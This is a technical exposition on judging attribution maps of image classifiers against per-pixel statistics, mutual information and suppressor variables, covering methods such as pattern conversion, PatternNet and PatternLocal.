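Suppose the task is to tell threes from eights. The simplest map subtracts the average three from the average eight:

$$D_i = \bar{x}_{i,8} - \bar{x}_{i,3}$$

It is bright on the left, where an eight has the strokes that close its loops and a three has gaps. But a given difference in brightness means less at a pixel that varies a great deal within each class. The t statistic takes this into account by dividing the difference by its standard error:

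$$t_i = \frac{D_i}{\sqrt{s_{i,8}^2/n_8 + s_{i,3}^2/n_3}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the pixel within a class and $n$ the number of images in that class. For all ten digits at once, the F statistic compares the spread between the class means with the spread inside the classes:

$$F_i = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{x}_{i,c}-\bar{x}_i)^2/(C-1)}{\sum_c\sum_{k \in c}(x_{k,i}-\bar{x}_{i,c})^2/(n-C)}$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $n$ the total number of images. A large $F$ indicates that at least one digit differs from the others at this pixel, but not which one.

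Correlation needs the label as a number, say 0 for a three and 1 for an eight:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k (x_{k,i}-\bar{x}_i)(y_k-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_{k,i}-\bar{x}_i)^2 \sum_k (y_k-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Its square is the share of the variance that a straight-line relation accounts for. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, point out that for two classes $r^2$ is closely related to the t test. If the test assumes equal variance in both classes, the link is exact:

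$$t_i = r_i\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r_i^2}}$$

The two maps therefore rank the pixels identically. With ten digits, correlating a pixel with the numbers 0 to 9 would make no sense, because a nine doesn't have more of any visible property than a three. Instead, each of the ten digits gets its own map, which compares it with the other nine. The corner pixels are black in every image, so r and t are both zero divided by zero there and must be set to zero manually.

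### Mutual information

All these statistics compare averages. If a pixel is mid-grey in every three, but black in half the eights and white in the other half, its average is the same in both classes. D, t and r are then all zero, even though the pixel's value always identifies the class.

Mutual information catches this. It measures by how much knowing the pixel reduces uncertainty about the label:

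$$I(X_i;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_i)$$

The entropy of the label, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, is 1 bit for two equally common classes and 3.32 bits for ten. $H(Y \mid X_i)$ is the average entropy that remains once the pixel is known. The grey pixel above carries 1 bit of information about the label, and a pixel that is on in 80 per cent of eights and 20 per cent of threes carries 0.28 bits.

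Mutual information is zero exactly when pixel and label are independent. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, build their definition of an important feature on the same condition, which involves no model:

$$\mathcal{F}^+_{\text{dep}} = \{\, d \mid X_d \not\perp Y \,\}$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "not independent of". In the synthetic images, every association is linear, so a pixel's covariance with the label is enough to test for dependence. Other data need a test that also detects nonlinear dependence.

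The probabilities come from counting. Guyon and Elisseeff give the example of a variable with four values in a three-class problem, which requires 12 joint frequencies. A pixel with 256 grey levels and ten digits would require 2,560, so people usually merge the grey levels into a few bins. *mnist_mi.py*, a public Python project, reduces each MNIST pixel to on or off and uses 10,000 images. The best pixel has 0.336 bits of information about the digit, the average pixel 0.089 and the median pixel 0.060. The entropy of the label is 3.318 bits, so even the best pixel removes only a tenth of the uncertainty. The scores of all 784 pixels add up to about 70 bits, 21 times the entropy of the label, because most pixels repeat information found in others. The sum of the scores in a region therefore doesn't measure the information in that region.

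### 784 tests and a correlation of 0.02

If no pixel had anything to do with the class, testing each of 784 pixels at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 39 "significant" pixels. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/784, or about 0.000064, and t has to exceed roughly 4.0 in absolute value. The chance of at least one false positive on the map is then at most 5 per cent.

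The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring pixels are similar, because their tests are largely redundant. A permutation test accounts for this similarity. One shuffles the labels, recomputes the whole map and records its largest score, then repeats this about a thousand times. A pixel in the real map counts as significant if its score exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima. The method also works for mutual information, which has no convenient t table.

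Neither correction deals with very large samples. Take a pixel whose correlation with the class is 0.02 over 60,000 images:

$$t = 0.02\sqrt{\frac{59{,}998}{1-0.0004}} \approx 4.9$$

The correlation passes the Bonferroni threshold comfortably, but $r^2$ is 0.0004, so the pixel explains 0.04 per cent of the variance. With two equally common classes, a classifier using only this pixel would be right about 51 per cent of the time. With 600 images, the same correlation would give a t of 0.5. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research in information systems, explains that p-values quickly approach zero in very large samples, and reports that many papers in that field support their hypotheses using only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient.

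Small samples produce the opposite error. With 50 images, a pixel needs a correlation of about 0.53 to pass, so large blank areas are likely even where the association is real. A map of p-values therefore depends as much on the size of the dataset as on the pixels. It is better to colour the map by an effect size, such as $r^2$ or mutual information, and use the test only to grey out pixels whose association could be due to chance. The count $n$ should also include only independent images, so twenty slices from one patient's scan should not count as twenty.

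### When a position means the same thing in every image

Per-pixel statistics and averaged attribution maps both depend on how well objects are aligned across images. In MNIST the digits are centred and similar in size, so the pixel at row 14, column 8 falls on roughly the same part of every eight. In photographs of dogs and cats, a fixed position may show an ear, a sofa or the sky. A map of per-pixel statistics for these photographs can still show differences in background. If people photograph dogs on grass and cats indoors, the lower corners will be greener for dogs, and a classifier could use that. But the map will show almost nothing about ears or muzzles, however well these separate the classes.

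The test images in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) show that a map of mean differences between classes can miss informative pixels. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T or an L made of four blocks on a noisy background, and the shape determines the class. In one version, each shape has a fixed position. An empty spot where the T would be is as informative as the L itself, so the pixels of both shapes count as informative in every image. In another version, the shape's position and orientation are random. Both shapes have the same area, so over thousands of images every position is about equally bright for either class, and the map of mean differences is nearly empty. Each image still contains informative pixels, but they have to be defined separately for each image.

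Registration, which warps every image onto a common template, can restore the correspondence if the images show the same kind of object with the same parts. It suits brains, retinas and perhaps faces seen from the front, but not dogs photographed from all sides, because they have no common template.

One can also test regions instead of single pixels. Cutting a digit into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the number of tests from 784 to 49, tolerates shifts of a pixel or two, and averages out noise. Guyon and Elisseeff show that averaging helps even if all the pixels in a block carry the same signal, as long as their noise is independent. But Kurth, Luders and Gaser (2015) note in *Voxel-Based Morphometry* that averaging dilutes the effect if only part of a region differs between the groups, and that boundaries drawn by hand depend on personal judgement. To compare a region map with an attribution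 map, one can average the attribution scores over the same regions, as Gevaert and colleagues do with image segments.

When an object's position varies between images, one can outline its parts and compute statistics for each part, such as the colour of the ears wherever they appear, as with relevance in the Breakout example. A mask only marks where the object is. Pixels inside it may be uninformative, and pixels outside it may be informative, like the source tags on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures, which lay outside any outline of a horse.

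Learned features work without outlines. A network trained on other images turns each photograph into a list of numbers, some of which respond to a pattern such as fur or a wheel wherever it occurs. One tests these numbers for association with the class, then finds where in each image the associated ones respond. The result depends on what the network learned. The network must also not be the classifier under study, because the map would then not be independent evidence about the data.

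### Two pixels and their product

Even when the images are aligned, a per-pixel map can miss the class information. Suppose two pixels are each +1 (light) or −1 (dark), independently and with equal probability, and the label is their product. Each pixel alone is then independent of the label, although the two together determine it.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 |
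| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1/4 |

The label has an entropy of 1 bit. If pixel 1 is light, the label is still +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the same holds if it is dark. Knowing both pixels settles the label:

$$I(X_1;Y) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

When the class is the exclusive-or of two pixels, each pixel alone carries 0 bits about the class, but together they carry 1 bit. The class means are all zero, and so are t, F and r. A single-pixel map is therefore blank at both pixels, even with more images. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) treats exclusive-or as the standard example of synergy, which is information that exists only in a combination.

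*On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022), which deals with attributes in tabular data, argues that true exclusive-or patterns are probably uncommon in real datasets, citing the practical success of feature selection methods that ignore them. This argument is weaker for images. If the two pixels are neighbours, a label of −1 means that one is light and the other dark, so there is an edge between them. Many objects appear light on dark in some photographs and dark on light in others, so their outline is informative but the brightness of any single pixel on it may not be. Pure exclusive-or patterns are probably rare in photographs too, but partial ones should be common.

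Clark and colleagues built an exclusive-or version of their images, in which the T and the L are both present and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs agree. Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as informative and describe this as equivalent to the definition of Wilming and colleagues. The two are equivalent only if a pixel's dependence on the class includes joint dependence with other pixels. The formula as written applies to one pixel at a time, so no pixel of either shape would qualify, because each is bright and dark equally often in both classes.

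### Conditional and joint information

Conditional mutual information measures what a pixel adds once another is known:

$$I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = H(Y \mid X_2) - H(Y \mid X_1,X_2)$$

In the exclusive-or case, the conditional information is 1 bit for either pixel. If the two pixels are instead copies of each other and each determines the label, each carries 1 bit alone, the pair still carries 1 bit, and the conditional information is 0. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly copies too, so a map of what each pixel adds to all the others would be almost blank even across an obviously informative dog. A map that scores each pixel alone avoids this problem but misses information that pixels carry only in combination. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) explains that conditional information also mixes what only this pixel provides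 with what it provides only together with the other. The classical measures cannot separate the two.

An exhaustive search can test every small group of pixels. MNIST has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.26 billion pairs, each of which would need its own test and add to the correction for multiple tests. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) tried such searches on data whose label was an exclusive-or of three variables. The data also included mixtures of those three. Ranking the variables singly gave a misleading order, but the three that set the label rose well up the list once the search covered pairs. Adding products of pixels as new features takes less computation. In the two-pixel example, the product has a correlation of 1 with the label. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend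 adding products if one suspects that variables depend on each other, as far as computing power allows.

For larger groups the trouble is counting. Estimates of mutual information from counts are too high on average, by roughly

$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

for $K_X$ pixel patterns, $K_Y$ classes and $N$ images. With one on/off pixel, ten digits and 10,000 images that is 0.0006 bits, which nobody would notice. Ten pixels have 1,024 patterns, and if all of them occurred the error would be about 0.66 bits. Thirty pixels have more than a billion.

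In *mnist_mi.py*, the joint mutual information estimate for the highest-scoring pixels reached the full entropy of the label at about 30 pixels, as if these determined the digit. The project then classified test images by looking up their pixel patterns among the stored ones. Accuracy rose from 0.21 with one pixel to a peak of 0.525, then fell to about zero as more pixels were added. The project's explanation is that the selection leaves out pixels that carry little information individually but that a network would use. This may limit the peak, but it can't explain the fall, because adding pixels never reduces the information present. The fall probably happened because there were so many possible patterns that most stored ones occurred only once. Each pattern therefore seemed to determine its label, but new images matched none of them.

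More sophisticated estimators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that the number of samples required typically grows exponentially with both the number of dimensions and the amount of information to be measured. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester (2018) proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a lower bound greater than the order of $\ln N$ from $N$ samples. For class labels, the number of pixels is a greater obstacle than this theorem, because the information about ten digits cannot exceed 3.32 bits, or 2.3 nats, while $\ln 60{,}000$ is about 11.

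Neural network estimators of mutual information were long unreliable on images. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) describes a 2019 test in which none of them was accurate on MNIST or a set of small photographs. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) recovers known mutual information values between pairs of 32 by 32 images from 100,000 samples, where competing methods failed. However, each of those images contains a single rectangle, which four numbers describe completely.

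In practice it is often easier to train a fresh classifier on the region and test it on new images. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that the best accuracy any classifier can reach depends on the mutual information between features and label. The accuracy of the fresh classifier therefore gives a lower bound on that information. If a classifier that sees only the background tells dogs from cats 90 per cent of the time, and the classes are equally common, the background carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Even high accuracy doesn't show that the original classifier uses the background, a point Gevaert and colleagues also make about remove-and-retrain, a test that deletes pixels and trains a new model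 on what is left.

### Brain maps from outside the training set

Neuroscientists used statistical maps long before such maps were used to check classifiers. Voxel-based morphometry compares brain scans of two groups, such as patients and healthy people, at every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. In the procedure Kurth and colleagues describe, software first corrects uneven brightness caused by the scanner's magnetic field and estimates how much grey matter each voxel contains. It then registers every brain to a template, first by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing the whole brain, then by warping it locally. If the warp enlarged a structure, a further step can scale its values down to preserve the original amount of tissue. The software then blurs the images, usually over 4 to 16 millimetres, and runs the same statistical test at each voxel, correcting for the number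 of tests in a way that accounts for the smoothness of the images.

Alignment is imperfect because some people lack folds that others have, and the blurring makes up for this. It also makes each voxel a weighted average of its surroundings, so the map cannot locate an effect more finely than the region averaged. Fred Bookstein argued that nobody should use the method on imperfectly registered images. Ashburner and Friston defended it in their reply, *Why voxel-based morphometry should be used*, but agreed that its findings can reflect systematic registration errors. If the warping fits patients' brains less well than healthy ones, the map will show a difference where no tissue is missing. The voxels there still carry class information in the registered images, and a classifier trained on those images could use them.

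A meta-analysis combines many such studies. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, used 77 of them, with 3,817 participants and 773 reported locations of tissue loss. Their software spreads each location over a small surrounding region and keeps the places where these regions overlap more than expected by chance. They then compared the resulting map with heatmaps from a classifier trained on a different collection of scans. Some patients in the 77 studies had mild cognitive impairment, so the map doesn't quite match the classifier's distinction between Alzheimer's disease and healthy. The map is also built from reported locations, so a blank area may only mean that the effects there were too weak to reach significance in most of the studies.

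A statistical map is a better check on a classifier when it comes from a sample independent of the training set, because every dataset contains chance patterns. Among a few hundred scans, some voxel will be darker in the patients by chance. A classifier may learn this difference, and a statistical map computed from the same scans will show it too, so the two will agree on something that isn't true of patients in general. The difference is unlikely to recur in a separate sample. Splitting one dataset in half guards against chance patterns but not against patterns caused by how the data was collected. If most patients were scanned on one machine and most healthy people on another, both halves will show the difference between the scanners. Likewise, the horse tags would appear in any random half of the PASCAL VOC photographs.

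A map from the training images is still useful because it shows what the classifier could have learned. A region that is informative on that map but blank on a map from an outside dataset may be a shortcut. But the region could also be blank because the outside dataset has too few participants or because its images were aligned with different software, so both explanations have to be ruled out first.

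## Why a pixel unrelated to the class can score highly

A classifier can use a pixel that is not associated with the class to estimate the noise in another pixel that is. A statistical map that tests pixels one at a time leaves the first pixel, called a suppressor, blank, while most attribution maps mark it. The two maps can therefore disagree even when the attribution map and the classifier are both working correctly.

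### Two pixels that share their noise

Let the class $s$ be +1 (dog) or −1 (cat) with equal probability, and let $d$ be noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the class. The first pixel records both, the second only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

For example, $x_1$ could be a pixel on the animal's fur, $x_2$ a pixel on the wall behind it, and $d$ the lighting, which brightens or darkens both. Pixel values here are relative to the average, so they can be negative.

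The wall pixel has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the class. The fur pixel has a correlation of 0.71. A classifier that sees only the fur pixel does best to go by its sign, which is right 84 per cent of the time. A classifier that sees both can subtract the lighting and is always right:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The fur pixel alone provides about 0.49 of the 1 bit needed to determine the class, the wall pixel alone provides 0, and the two together provide the full bit. The wall pixel therefore adds about 0.51 bits once the fur pixel is known.

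The image (0.5, −0.5) shows a dog in dim light, with $s = 1$ and $d = -0.5$. The gradient is (1, −1) for every image, so gradient times input and integrated gradients from (0, 0) both give 0.5 to each pixel, which assigns half the credit for "dog" to the wall.

The map is correct about the model, which does rely on the wall pixel, $x_2$. When $x_2$ is replaced by its mean of 0 in every image, only $x_1$ is left, and accuracy falls from 100 to 84 per cent. But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that walls differ between dog and cat pictures.

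The wall pixel's score is $-d$, so it changes with the light. For (1.5, 0.5), a dog in bright light, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Over all dogs, the signed scores average 1 and 0, which hides the suppressor, but their absolute values average about 1.17 and 0.80. Whether a suppressor appears on an averaged map can therefore depend on whether the software takes absolute values before or after averaging.

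A suppressor scores highly only if it tracks the noise well. Suppose the wall pixel also has its own noise, with variance $\tau^2$. The best weights are then in the ratio $1 : -1/(1+\tau^2)$. The wall pixel gets half the weight of the fur pixel if its own noise has the same standard deviation as the lighting, and a tenth if that standard deviation is three times as large. The wall pixel can also get more weight than the fur pixel. If the wall shows the lighting at half strength, the classifier has to double the wall pixel's value before subtracting it, so the gradient is (1, −2).

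### What the proofs cover

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same two-pixel example to test attribution methods on the simplest possible network, a weighted sum. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only in how they handle ReLUs. This network has none, so all three methods return the weights. The noise largely determines the direction of those weights, because they have to cancel it. If the lighting affected the wall twice as strongly as the fur, the weights would become (1, −0.5), even though nothing about dogs and cats had changed.

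For this network, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies each input by its weight. Kindermans and colleagues split that product into a class part and a noise part. For the dog in dim light, the class part is (1, 0) and the noise part is (−0.5, 0.5), for a total of (0.5, 0.5). The noise cancels when the classifier sums over pixels, but it remains in the map because the map shows each pixel separately.

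Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extend the analysis to noise of any strength. Their noise is normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in the two pixels and correlation $c$ between them, and only the first pixel differs between the classes. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

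$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

The suppressor has a non-zero weight whenever the noise in the two pixels is correlated. From this they derive what each method returns. The two-pixel example is the extreme case in which the correlation is 1 and both standard deviations are 1. For the image (0.5, −0.5) the scores are:

| Method | Fur pixel | Wall pixel (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
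| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, basic relevance propagation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME with random samples around the image (up to scale) | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The LIME result assumes that the samples come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The fitted weights are then approximately proportional to the gradient. The version that blanks out regions gives 0.5 to each pixel here if the blank value is 0 and there is no penalty. For integrated gradients, the score in a linear model is $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, so a suppressor escapes only when it has the same value as in the reference image. (The formula printed in the paper has squared pixel values instead, a slip that doesn't change the conclusion.)

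Interventional Shapley values fill in hidden pixels without regard to the visible ones, while conditional Shapley values take the visible ones into account and so respect the correlations in the data. Conditional values give the wall pixel, a suppressor, less credit than interventional values do, but still more than zero. When only the wall is visible, the expected output is 0, the same as for a blank image. But when the fur is visible, adding the wall raises the expected output from 0.46 to 1, and the wall pixel gets half of that rise.

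A method that uses only the model and the image cannot avoid this problem. Imagine a second dataset in which $x_1 = s/2$ and $x_2 = -s/2$, with no noise. The same classifier, $x_1 - x_2$, is still always right, and the image (0.5, −0.5) is still a dog. Any such method must therefore return the same map for this image as before, even though each pixel now determines the class by itself. To tell the datasets apart, a method must use other images. Wilming and colleagues found several methods that give the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use the statistics of the data. One of these, the M-plot, averages the output over all images in which a pixel has a given value. For the wall pixel, that average is always 0.

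The proofs assume a linear classifier that is optimal for its data, noise with the same normal distribution in both classes, and a suppressor entirely independent of the class. They refute the general inference that a highlighted pixel must be associated with the class, since one counterexample is enough. They do not show how often suppressors occur in photographs or how highly suppressors score in a deep network. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to have some association with the class, and acknowledge that the correct score is then unclear.

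### From weights to a pattern

Brain researchers met the problem earlier, because they often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and plot the weights as a map. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), the equivalent of the fur pixel is a sensor that picks up both brain activity and the heartbeat, and the equivalent of the wall pixel is a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used the classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the intended target in place.

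Their remedy reverses the direction of the model. A classifier computes its output from the pixels, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. One can instead ask how the pixels vary with that output:

$$x = a\,f(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the pattern, with one number per pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever part of the image is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with $f(x)$ removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves only one solution:

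$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}[x, f(x)]}{\text{Var}[f(x)]} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\text{Var}[f(x)]}$$

$\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. In the example the fur pixel has variance 2, the wall pixel has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the output is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which gives the suppressor a score of 0. The calculation has to use the covariance matrix of the actual images, which includes the differences between classes. The covariance matrix of the noise alone, whose entries are all 1, would give (0, 0). Wilming and colleagues use the noise matrix in their version, which makes the informative pixel's score too low but leaves the suppressor's at 0.

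With several outputs, the formula is $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, where the columns of $W$ are the weights for each output and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Weights and patterns are proportional if the pixels are uncorrelated and the outputs are too, which almost never happens in photographs.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on artificial recordings from an 8 by 8 grid of sensors, which amount to small images. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distracting signal appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression on 100 such datasets of 1,000 samples each. Its weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true class pattern, and they were often large in the upper right corner, where there was no class signal. The correlation rose to 0.76 with a penalty on large weights,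 or to 0.65 with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. After the weights were converted to patterns, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99.

A map of each sensor's covariance with the class did as well as the pattern, without using a classifier. For a model fitted by least squares, the map and the pattern are the same up to scale, so the pattern is a statistical map of the kind made by testing one pixel at a time. For other models, the pattern depends on the classifier only through its outputs.

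Because of that dependence, the pattern of an imperfect classifier can give a score to a pixel the classifier ignores. The weaker classifier $f(x) = x_1$ ignores the wall, but its output still contains the lighting. The wall varies with the lighting, so the pattern is (1, 0.5). The formula thus gives the wall pixel half the fur pixel's score here, although it gives the wall pixel zero when the classifier relies on it. Haufe and colleagues state that, in general, noise left in the output reappears in the pattern, and they advise checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Even when the classifier is accurate, the pattern should not be read as a map of which pixels the model relies on.

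### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues apply the idea to each unit of a deep network separately. For a unit that computes $y = w \cdot x$, the method splits the input $x$ into a signal, which varies with $y$, and a distractor, which does not. In a good split, no weighted sum of the distractor's components can predict $y$. If the signal is proportional to $y$, written $ay$, the solution is again $a = \text{Cov}[x, y]/\text{Var}[y]$.

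The ReLU requires a refinement, because a unit's weights then need to cancel noise only for inputs that make $y$ positive. The method therefore estimates one pattern from those inputs and another from the rest. For the positive side,

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[x y] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w \cdot E_+[x y] - w \cdot E_+[x]\,E[y]}$$

where $E_+$ is the average over inputs with positive $y$ and $E$ the average over all inputs. Once these patterns are known, producing a map takes a single backward pass like the one for the gradient, with one substitution. PatternNet uses $a_+$ in place of each unit's weights and returns an image of the detected signal. PatternAttribution uses the products of $w$ and $a_+$, entry by entry, and returns each pixel's contribution to the output. In the two-pixel example both give (1, 0).

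Both methods need a large set of training images to estimate the patterns. For VGG-16, a 16-layer network, Kindermans and colleagues used half the training photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The estimation took three to four hours on four graphics processors and has to be done only once per network. In the higher layers, the direction of a unit's weights captured barely more of its signal than a random direction did, while the learned patterns captured far more.

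They also replaced patches of the photographs with their mean colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when the scores came from PatternAttribution with its separate positive pattern. It fell more slowly with the simpler proportional pattern than with weight times input. This test measures how much the classifier relies on the patches, but in the two-pixel example the classifier relies on the suppressor, which the method is designed to leave out. A good result therefore doesn't confirm that the method removes suppressors.

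The guarantee of a zero score covers a single layer. Suppose that a network first computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and then outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$. This is the same function as $x_1 - x_2$, and the pattern of the last unit is (1, 0), so the whole signal goes back through $h_1$. But $h_1$ equals $s + 2d$ and is full of lighting. Its pattern is

$$a = \frac{(3,\ 2)}{5} = (0.6,\ 0.4)$$

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both return (0.6, 0.4), so the suppressor again gets a nonzero score. Each step removes what is noise for one unit, which can differ from what is noise for the class. In a deep network, many units in the lower layers will resemble $h_1$.

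### PatternLocal

A single pattern for the whole dataset also fails when the informative pixels act only in combination. If the class is an exclusive-or of two pixels, neither pixel has any covariance with a perfect classifier's output, and the pattern is blank. Close to one particular image, however, the output does rise or fall with each pixel. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore compute a separate pattern around every image they explain. Their method, PatternLocal, has five steps:

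1. Describe the image by a shorter list of numbers, $h(x)$, such as one number per region. For small images the pixels themselves will do.
2. Fit a weighted sum with weights $w$ to the classifier's behaviour near the image, using LIME or a similar method.
3. Describe every training image in the same way, and give it a weight $\Pi$ that is larger the more closely it resembles the image under study.
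4. Calculate the output of the weighted sum for each training image, $\tilde y = w \cdot h(x)$.
5. Find the pattern that best reconstructs the training images from these outputs:

$$a = \arg\min_u\; E\left[\Pi(x)\,\lVert h(x) - u\,\tilde y \rVert^2\right] + \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$$

This is kernel-weighted regression, where the kernel is the rule that sets the weights $\Pi$. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when few training images are close. If the features and $\tilde y$ both average zero in the neighbourhood, the solution is the pattern formula with local statistics:

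$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}_\Pi[h(x), \tilde y]}{\text{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y] + \lambda}$$

This holds only if the software first subtracts the local averages. Otherwise, a region that is equally bright in all the nearby images can get a high score just for being bright. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ in the regression instead of the true label because a regression on the true label would explain the task rather than the model.

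Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three pixels, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses the product $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, in which $x_3$ cancels $d$ from the other two pixels, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. At the image (1, −1, 0), the gradient of this product is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor has the highest score. They prove that PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero, but their proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, which are correct only if the neighbourhood is very wide.

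The effect of the kernel's width can be calculated exactly if $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are all standard normal and the kernel is a bell curve. With a very wide kernel, the pattern is proportional to (−1, 1, 0). With a kernel whose standard deviation is 1, it is proportional to (−1, 1, 1), so the suppressor scores as highly as the informative pixels. With a very narrow kernel, the pattern approaches the gradient, (−1, 1, 2), because images in a small enough neighbourhood vary about equally in all directions and so lack the correlation needed to identify the suppressor. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to contain the correlated noise, but narrow enough that a weighted sum still describes the classifier.

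Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width by comparing maps with the known informative pixels of artificial images. PatternLocal did better than its competitors on these images in most settings. A user with real photographs can't choose the width this way, because the informative pixels aren't known. The method also needs enough training images near the one under study, which may be hard to get for medical data or rare classes. The images must also be aligned, because step 3 applies the regions of one image to all the others, so the method suits registered brain scans better than photographs of dogs.

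### Informative pixels that the model ignores

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model ignores an informative pixel because another carries the same information, as with the heights in centimetres and inches. Suppose that two pixels both equal the class exactly, $x_1 = x_2 = s$. Then every classifier of the form

$$f(x) = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_2$$

is always right, whatever the value of $t$. With $t = 1$ the classifier ignores the second pixel. With $t = 0.5$ it uses both equally, and with $t = 3$ the second pixel has a weight of −2, although it is bright exactly when the class is +1. The gradient is different each time, while the data and the outputs stay the same. A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, but a penalty on absolute weights is indifferent between all values of $t$ from 0 to 1.

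The pattern is (1, 1) for every $t$, because both pixels vary with the output. This suits a biologist looking for all the places where a disease leaves traces. But at $t = 1$ the pattern is misleading for a developer who wants to know what happens if a camera fault destroys the second pixel, because the output will not change.

A pixel can be redundant without being an exact copy of another. If $x_1 = s + e$ and $x_2 = x_1 + e'$, where $e$ and $e'$ are independent standard normal noise, the second pixel is a noisier copy of the first. By itself it identifies the class 76 per cent of the time, but the best classifier gives it no weight because all its information about the class is already in $x_1$. If the two pixels instead each record the class with their own independent noise, a good classifier uses both, because averaging them reduces the noise.

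### Two tests for each pixel

A suppressor and a redundant pixel are opposites, and two tests can tell them apart. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, combine a univariate test, which asks whether a feature is associated with the class by itself, with a multivariate one, which asks whether it still helps once all the other features are known. Applied to pixels, the results are:

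| Associated with the class alone? | Adds information to the other pixels? | What the pixel may be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Informative and needed | The fur pixel, $s + d$ |
| Yes | No | Redundant | The degraded copy, $x_1 + e'$ |
| No | Yes | A suppressor or part of a combination | The wall pixel, $d$ |
| No | No | Irrelevant | Noise that no other pixel shares |

Weichwald and colleagues tried this on brain recordings from 17 men who had been told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They summarised each recording as the strength of six brain signals. Across the group, all six differed between the two conditions. For the multivariate test, they trained a classifier on all six signals, then shuffled one signal at a time between trials and checked whether accuracy fell. Accuracy fell for only two signals, one from the area that controls movement and one from the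 visual area. The other four were redundant, and the researchers conclude that the instruction affected them only indirectly, through other brain activity.

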